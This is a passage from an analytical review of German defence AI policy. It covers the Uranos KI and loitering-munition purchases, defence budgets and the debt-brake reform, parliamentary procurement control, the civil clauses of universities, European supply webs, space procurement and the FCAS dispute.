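They suggest testing the software on a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the weapon, using AI-driven opponents and data from real Bundeswehr missions. They would also turn the Army's existing test units into a permanent laboratory for all services, but they admit that there is no easy way out of the dilemma. Simulation would let testers repeat dangerous situations cheaply after every update. It would not show how the system copes with conditions the simulation leaves out, or settle who is liable when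 an approved update fails.

### What Germany has bought since 2025

*Master and Servant* mentions Eastern Flank, a successor to MITA that would combine drone surveillance with weapons and hand over target data automatically. The project, since renamed Uranos KI, is now a major purchase, which parliament's budget committee approved on 3 December 2025 (Defense News, *New projects bring German 2025 military equipment spending near 40bn*, 2025). Uranos KI will process data from drones, satellites and radar stations, first for the German armoured brigade in Lithuania and eventually for all army brigades. The Bundeswehr says in an announcement quoted by the arms fair organiser DSEI that it will integrate commercially available components and initially buy eight complete systems in parallel from two manufacturers.

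The choice of reconnaissance and commercial parts fits the 2023 diagnosis, but the way the Bundeswehr is buying the system does not, because Uranos KI is a separate programme with competing suppliers, not part of a larger weapon. The programme is still slow. *German army preparing to introduce dozens of AI systems from 2027*, a Ukrainian report that draws on the German newspaper Handelsblatt, gives mid-2027 as the planned date for the first version to reach two battalions in Lithuania, which would be about four and a half years after the MITA demonstration.

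Loitering munitions are a bigger challenge to the diagnosis. In April 2025 defence ministry sources announced a first purchase of partly autonomous attack drones, in small numbers so that troops could gain experience, according to Baltic News' *Game changer* (2025). C4ISRNET's *Once reluctant Germany goes big on one way attack drones* (2026) reports that on 25 February 2026 the budget committee approved contracts worth €268 million each for Helsing and another German start-up, Stark Defence. The first order was for 4,300 drones from Helsing and 2,200 from Stark, according to *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* by the defence news site Großwald. The army began its first tactical tests of such drones in Lithuania on 22 November 2026, along with an AI targeting tool, according to The Straits Times' *German army starts testing kamikaze drones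 and AI targeting tool in Lithuania* (2026).

In 2023 Borchert and colleagues wrote that Germany's preference for legitimacy over military effect "will undoubtedly continue to determine political visions" for defence AI. This was too confident, because thousands of attack drones are a conspicuous use of the technology and the army wants more. By June 2026 its chief, Lieutenant General Christian Freuding, was seeking a rapid expansion of drones and autonomous weapon systems, as the news agency dpa reports in *German army to expand drone deployment* (2026).

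Russia's invasion and the money that followed explain the timing better than the theory does. One could argue that these weapons satisfy "Never Again Alone" because they protect an ally, and many politicians may well see it that way. But if the same identity can justify both avoiding attack drones and buying thousands of them, it is little help in predicting what Germany will do next.

Other parts of the diagnosis have held up. Germany still keeps a person in charge. The drones hover until an operator orders the attack, according to DW's *Budget panel approves drone deal for Lithuania brigade* (2026). Parliament also approved a smaller scheme than the ministry had wanted. It capped each contract at €1 billion and required a new vote for anything beyond that, according to Table.Media's *Bundestag’s Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026). This may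 reflect the old search for acceptance, but lawmakers also had an ordinary reason for caution, since the drones were new and, by STARK's own announcement (2026), full delivery depends on successful qualification.

The lack of a strategy is the most persistent problem. The ministry expected an implementation strategy for defence AI by the end of 2023, but it had not appeared by January 2024. In October 2025 researchers and industry representatives were still asking for a strategy on the use of military AI, according to Table.Media. Beitzinger, Gehringer and Spreen made the same demand in *More AI for Defence and Resilience*, after a workshop with more than 50 experts that autumn. They want more military AI and hold that responsibility for its use lies with humans. They also ask for different planning and procurement and a change of mindset in the ministry and the forces. The ministry may have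 plans that outsiders can't see, but its orders for Uranos KI and the drones show only what it is buying, not how the parts should work together.

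## Money, procurement and industry in Germany and Europe

Germany could order thousands of drones in 2026 because it had far more money for defence than its 2022 budget plans allowed. When Chancellor Scholz announced the special fund, Schütz, Verbovszky and Borchert (2022) doubted in *Beware of Potemkin* that it would change much, and proposed ways to distinguish a lasting policy change from an apparent one. The paper covers defence as a whole, but military AI depends on the same budgets, contracts and suppliers.

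### Three tests for the Zeitenwende

Their scepticism came from experience. In 2015 defence minister Ursula von der Leyen had announced "trend reversals" in personnel, spending and equipment. Between 2014 and 2021 defence spending rose from 1.2 to 1.5 per cent of GDP and the share of it spent on major equipment from 13 to 18.5 per cent, both still below NATO's targets of 2 and 20 per cent. Medium-term plans showed a flat budget, but parliament granted more than planned almost every year. This made it hard for the ministry and industry to prepare large projects. Replacements were delayed, and the old equipment became more expensive to run.

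In their article, Schütz and colleagues assess how Germany reasons about force, sets priorities and carries out its decisions. German politicians had long avoided the word "war". In 2009 defence minister Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg caused consternation in the government by calling the situation in Afghanistan "warlike". Schütz and colleagues would see change if politicians accepted force as a legitimate tool of foreign policy and took more risks with new technology. In spring 2022 the researchers still saw the old reluctance about force, because Berlin was discussing missile defence and not long-range weapons. Germany has since changed somewhat by this measure. Defence minister Pistorius has said since 2023 that the Bundeswehr must become *kriegstüchtig*, fit for war, and parliament has approved attack drones.

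On 27 February 2022 the main parties agreed on the need for change, but by the budget debate of 23 March they were blaming each other for past neglect. The government's financial plan did not include the 2 per cent of GDP that Scholz had promised. Schütz and colleagues suspected that the coalition wanted quick political credit and would leave the hard budget decisions to its successor. That is roughly what happened. The coalition broke up over the budget in November 2024, and parliament changed the borrowing rules only after the next election.

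They listed the usual complaints about how German procurement is run: risk-averse officials, lawsuits, contradictory political signals, late and faulty deliveries, and military equipment that has to meet civilian safety rules. Such a system can absorb only so much money at once, so a sudden increase in funding might lead to waste before it delivered any weapons.

None of the three tests has a pass mark, so a government and its critics could easily disagree about whether it had made progress on them. The article's proposal for innovation is more concrete, though it doesn't include a sum. Parliament would create a permanent budget line for defence innovation and experimentation, building on a smaller item in the 2021 budget. The budget line would pay for national demonstration projects, match money from the European Defence Fund, which supports joint research by EU countries, and encourage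 work with NATO's innovation programmes. A member of parliament would act as ambassador for the budget, hold hearings and check what the money achieved. The special fund's allocation for research and AI is the closest existing equivalent, but it expires with the fund.

### What €100 billion could buy

The special fund pays 19 per cent value-added tax on top of the net price, so €100 billion buys equipment worth about €84 billion (100 ÷ 1.19). The other €16 billion returns to public budgets as tax revenue. The Bundeswehr pays the same tax on purchases from its regular budget, so a euro from the fund buys as much equipment as a euro from that budget.

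The regular budget was the larger problem. The government planned to hold it at €50.1 billion until 2026, and Schütz and colleagues calculated that the special fund would run out by 2025 if it had to cover the gap between the regular budget and 2 per cent of GDP. A flat budget also buys less as prices rise. In *German Defense Spending*, a DGAP policy brief, Mölling, Schütz and Hellmonds (2023) put the normal loss of purchasing power at 2 to 3 per cent a year. At 2.5 per cent, €50.1 billion after four years buys only what €45.4 billion bought at the start. Salaries and running costs are paid first, so most of the loss falls on new equipment.

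Schütz and colleagues wrote in the 2022 article that the fund looked like a public relations stunt compared with the roughly €30 billion a year Germany would invest if it already spent 2 per cent of GDP on defence. The comparison is hard to follow. Two per cent of German GDP was just under €80 billion in 2022, and a fifth of that, NATO's guideline for equipment, is about €15 billion. Their figure assumes a share nearly twice as high. Under the guideline, the fund was worth more than six years of equipment spending, which seems too much to dismiss as a stunt.

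### The 2023 forecasts and the debt-brake reform

The special fund was meant to close gaps in Germany's commitments to NATO, but by June 2023 it could no longer do so, according to Mölling and colleagues. They forecast that Germany would miss the 2 per cent target by around €8 billion in 2026, even if it spent the fund as fast as possible, and by €40 billion in 2027, when the fund would be empty. They put the total shortfall through 2028 at about €90 billion, which implies roughly €42 billion in 2028.

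Their short-term remedy was to let the ministry use up to 20 per cent of the fund over two years for ammunition, exercises and similar needs. They admitted that this would undermine the fund's main advantage, which was to guarantee money for long projects. For the longer term they proposed two things:

- An armaments strategy would treat the defence industry as part of Germany's security of supply. The Bundeswehr could buy finished American systems to close urgent gaps, but the government would decide which technologies Germany must keep and which it could develop with European partners or buy from them.
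- A "security decade" would set spending and revenue for ten years, starting with the next government. Defence would get about 0.5 per cent of GDP more and climate action a similar amount. With other areas such as digital infrastructure, the extra cost would come to somewhat more than 1 per cent of GDP a year.

The forecasts have not come true. Mölling and colleagues had expected little room for higher spending "at least if the debt limit is still maintained". That limit, the debt brake, is a constitutional rule that keeps the federal government's structural deficit to 0.35 per cent of GDP. In March 2025 parliament exempted defence spending above 1 per cent of GDP from it. The regular defence budget rose to about €62 billion in 2025 and €83 billion in 2026, when the special fund supplied roughly another €25 billion. Two per cent of GDP is now around €90 billion, so spending in 2026 exceeds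 that level instead of falling short as predicted. The government plans further increases, so the forecast for 2027 no longer has a basis either.

The reform is close to the 2022 article's recommendation to confront the constitutional limits openly and stop working around them with one-off funds. In the same month parliament created a second special fund of €500 billion over twelve years for infrastructure and climate protection. At about €42 billion a year, or nearly 1 per cent of GDP, it is similar in scale to the security decade, but it lacks the single security concept that Mölling and colleagues wanted to put first. The cabinet had already adopted a strategy for the security and defence industry in December 2024.

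Now that the money is available, execution matters most. Parliament eased procurement law in 2022 and again at the start of 2026, among other things by making it harder for losing bidders to delay a contract. It still votes on large contracts.

### Parliament's vote on large contracts

The budget committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, must approve every military purchase above €25 million before the ministry can sign the contract. The 2022 article proposes abolishing this threshold, while the 2023 brief proposes raising it to €50 million. Schütz wrote the two texts with different co-authors, so the milder proposal may reflect the views of his 2023 co-authors rather than a change in his own.

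The proposed increase to €50 million would mostly correct the threshold for inflation, while abolishing the threshold would end a form of parliamentary control. The threshold was set at 50 million marks in 1981, which Mölling and colleagues calculate is about €42 million in today's prices.

Both texts argue that fewer votes would save time and give special interests fewer chances to shape a project. But a company that can no longer lobby the committee can lobby the ministry, where the public sees less of it. Weapons contracts also bind budgets for decades, and the committee is one of the few bodies outside the ministry that examine them before anyone signs. It used this power to cap the attack drone contracts. Most of the delays that Schütz and colleagues list arise outside the committee, in the procurement agency, the courts and the factories.

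The threshold probably did little to slow early work on AI. If Germany spent only about €50 million a year on defence AI software, spread over many projects, few of them can have reached €25 million. The threshold matters more now that the Bundeswehr buys AI in large separate contracts, but those would also exceed a €50 million threshold. The best argument for raising it is that the committee would have more time for these large contracts.

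### Civilian research and the arms industry

Germany's civilian AI research is only partly open to the Bundeswehr. In 1986 the University of Bremen adopted the first civil clause, a voluntary commitment not to do military research, and more than 70 universities and colleges later followed. Borchert and colleagues point out that these clauses keep the armed forces from benefiting directly from federal programmes that included six AI centres and money for 100 new professorships. The German Research Center for AI, a pioneer since the late 1980s, did not work on defence either.

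Borchert and colleagues' own figures make it unlikely that most German AI start-ups consider themselves bound by the clause, a possibility they also raise. The German AI Association, which followed the clause in 2023, had about 400 member companies, equivalent to 6 per cent of the more than 6,600 AI start-ups founded since 1995 that a government survey counted. Borchert and colleagues had also heard rumours that the association would soon drop the clause.

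In 2022 they suggested that each institute should decide for itself, after assessing a project's ethical, legal and social consequences. They do not demand that universities abolish the civil clause. They also called it inconsistent that some universities with such a clause worked with Chinese universities close to the People's Liberation Army, as journalists had found. Bavaria went further in 2024 and banned civil clauses by law. But a ban does not make anyone take up military research, and a university that publishes openly and admits international students has practical reasons to avoid secret work.

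In 2020 the federal government named AI a national key technology in its strategy for the security and defence industry, but the defence ministry's concept says that the Bundeswehr does not drive AI innovation. Borchert and colleagues call these statements conflicting, though a government can promote a technology and leave the lead to civilian firms. Leaving the lead to them is difficult when military needs have hardly any civilian equivalent, as with AI that works with very little data and sends almost no signals that an enemy could detect or jam. If the Bundeswehr does not order such AI, German developers have no first customer at home.

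A start-up that wins an order still has to put its software into another company's weapon, and that company can resist the change. The three authors also worried that a digital newcomer could itself become a monopolist if it owned the platform on which everyone else's software runs. They therefore proposed a "Bundeswehr Digital Commons", in which the Bundeswehr would run the platform and companies would offer applications through defined interfaces. Anyone who wanted data from the platform would also have to contribute data.

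They also suggested that independent design bureaus compete to design new systems and that a large manufacturer then build the winning design, so that small firms could take part without owning a factory. The idea suits hardware better than AI, because a program's developers usually have to keep changing it after delivery, and handing it over to a separate producer would make that harder.

Access to private capital was another worry in 2022 and 2023. Investors and some state-owned banks avoided arms companies because they feared breaking rules on sustainable investment. Raising money has since become easier, at least for the best-known firms. Helsing, for example, raised €600 million in a single round in June 2025.

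### Supply webs and a framework nation for AI

The authors want Germany to use its industry to tie allies in Europe together. They start from geoeconomics, the use of trade, investment and technology for political ends. Arms makers need raw materials such as gallium and titanium. These often come from a few countries, including China and Russia, and a supplier can cut off exports in a crisis.

Schütz and colleagues propose replacing supply chains with "supply webs". A chain gets each part from one place and stops if that place fails. In a web, factories in several allied countries can make the same component, share stocks and take over from each other at short notice. Schütz and colleagues would begin with armoured vehicles, where German industry dominates. Webs require spare capacity that earns little in peacetime, and the proposal does not say who would pay for it.

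A web also requires partners to trust Germany as a supplier. Before Russia's 2022 invasion, Germany had stopped Estonia from passing old German weapons on to Ukraine, and Schütz and colleagues write that Germany would have to guarantee exports of components to allies. Trust matters even more for AI, because a partner can use a tank for years without asking Germany again, but software needs frequent updates. In 2023 it was also unclear how German export rules would treat military algorithms.

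NATO's framework nation concept, which Germany introduced in 2014, offers a model. A larger country provides the core of a multinational unit and smaller ones attach their forces to it. Borchert and colleagues describe three ways in which Germany could play this role for defence AI:

| Germany's contribution | What partners would get | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Access to computing power and the Bundeswehr's new digital centres | The service has to reach the battlefield, where an enemy will jam connections |
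| Software | AI-driven opponents for training and planning, or decision software for systems such as FCAS | Partners would depend on German updates and export permits |
| Ethics | A digital laboratory to test whether military AI meets agreed values | Partners have to agree on the values and accept the results |

Hardware is difficult partly because the paper makes battlefield use a condition and elsewhere warns against central systems. The ethics laboratory would make the best use of what sets Germany apart, and it needs no connection to the front. But Germany would first have to make its own vague principles testable.

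The three authors applied similar ideas to NATO in *Adaptive Portfolio*, a report for GLOBSEC, a think tank in Bratislava. GLOBSEC's announcement of the report says that innovation strengthens NATO's political leadership, military organisation and industrial base. GLOBSEC's *Future Security & Defence Council* (2022), a summary of a dinner briefing in Washington, names Borchert as lead author. It adds that the report deals with geoeconomics, innovation and defence spending, and urges the alliance to "test to failure", train more and take risks.

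The word "portfolio" points to a method the authors also recommended to the German ministry, valuing research projects as investors value options. Suppose a prototype costs €2 million and has a 20 per cent chance of working. If it works, a further €20 million would produce something worth €50 million. A ministry that commits all €22 million at the start can expect to lose 22 − 0.2 × 50 = €12 million. If it pays for the prototype first and continues only after a success, it can expect to gain 0.2 × (50 − 20) − 2 = €4 million. The method favours many small experiments, which suits AI, but someone must estimate what a military capability is worth, and the ministry must be willing to stop projects that fail.

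### Sovereignty and speed in space

Schütz's later work at the Bertelsmann Stiftung dealt with European security and technology more broadly. The Stiftung published *What's in a Number?*, which he and Helena Quis wrote in June 2025 about how Europe could become more resilient by using NATO's new goal of spending 1.5 per cent of GDP on wider security needs. The longest available text he wrote alone in this period is about space.

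In *Buying Time, Building Sovereignty*, Schütz (2026) describes a conflict between buying quickly and buying from European industry, which also affects AI. European armed forces need satellites quickly because many officials expect Russia to be capable of attacking another European country by the late 2020s, but building a European industry that could supply all the satellites would take longer. Germany plans to invest €35 billion in military space. Schütz notes that spending about €5 billion a year would require industry to at least double its capacity, which he considers unrealistic.

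He recommends that governments order from both European and foreign suppliers for now, and tell European companies openly that speed comes first. Meanwhile, he wants them to reform the European Space Agency's rule that spreads contracts among the countries that fund it, use selective "buy European" policies and set up a Strategic Space Fund to keep promising firms in Europe. He also wants states to buy services from competing companies, as NASA has done, though he warns that American conditions differ. Commercial customers provided only about a quarter of the European space industry's revenue in 2024, down from almost half in the early 2010s.

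The 2023 brief gave similar advice on weapons. The temporary track risks becoming permanent. Schütz and his co-authors warned in 2022 that purchases from outside Europe can shut European suppliers out of a market for a generation of weapons. This danger is smaller for low-orbit satellites, which need replacing after a few years, than for fighter aircraft.

### FCAS as a test of cooperation

The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) is the hardest test of these ideas, because France, Germany and Spain want to develop a fighter, drones and a data network together. Mölling and colleagues expected cooperation to lower costs and make forces more compatible, but conceded that the A400M transport aircraft, the Eurofighter and the NH90 helicopter had not met those expectations. National industrial interests and political symbolism had come before efficiency. In 2023 they already saw signs of the same problem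 in FCAS.

They were right to worry. In 2025 Dassault, the French company that leads work on the fighter, and Airbus, which represents Germany, argued publicly over control of the project, and the governments missed their own end-of-year deadline for settling the dispute. In February 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz questioned whether Germany needed the same aircraft as France, which wants one that can carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier. The dispute is over the shares and requirements of two countries with large aircraft industries, and a better German AI strategy would not have prevented it.

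FCAS still matters for German AI. Of the six new AI companies that Borchert and colleagues profiled in 2023, five were working on it. When AI is added piecemeal to a large programme like this and the aircraft project stalls, the software can lose its customer, however good it is. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that French and German officials were considering giving up the joint fighter and concentrating on the shared data network. This would separate the software from the aircraft and save part of the cooperation, provided that each country's aircraft could connect to the same network.
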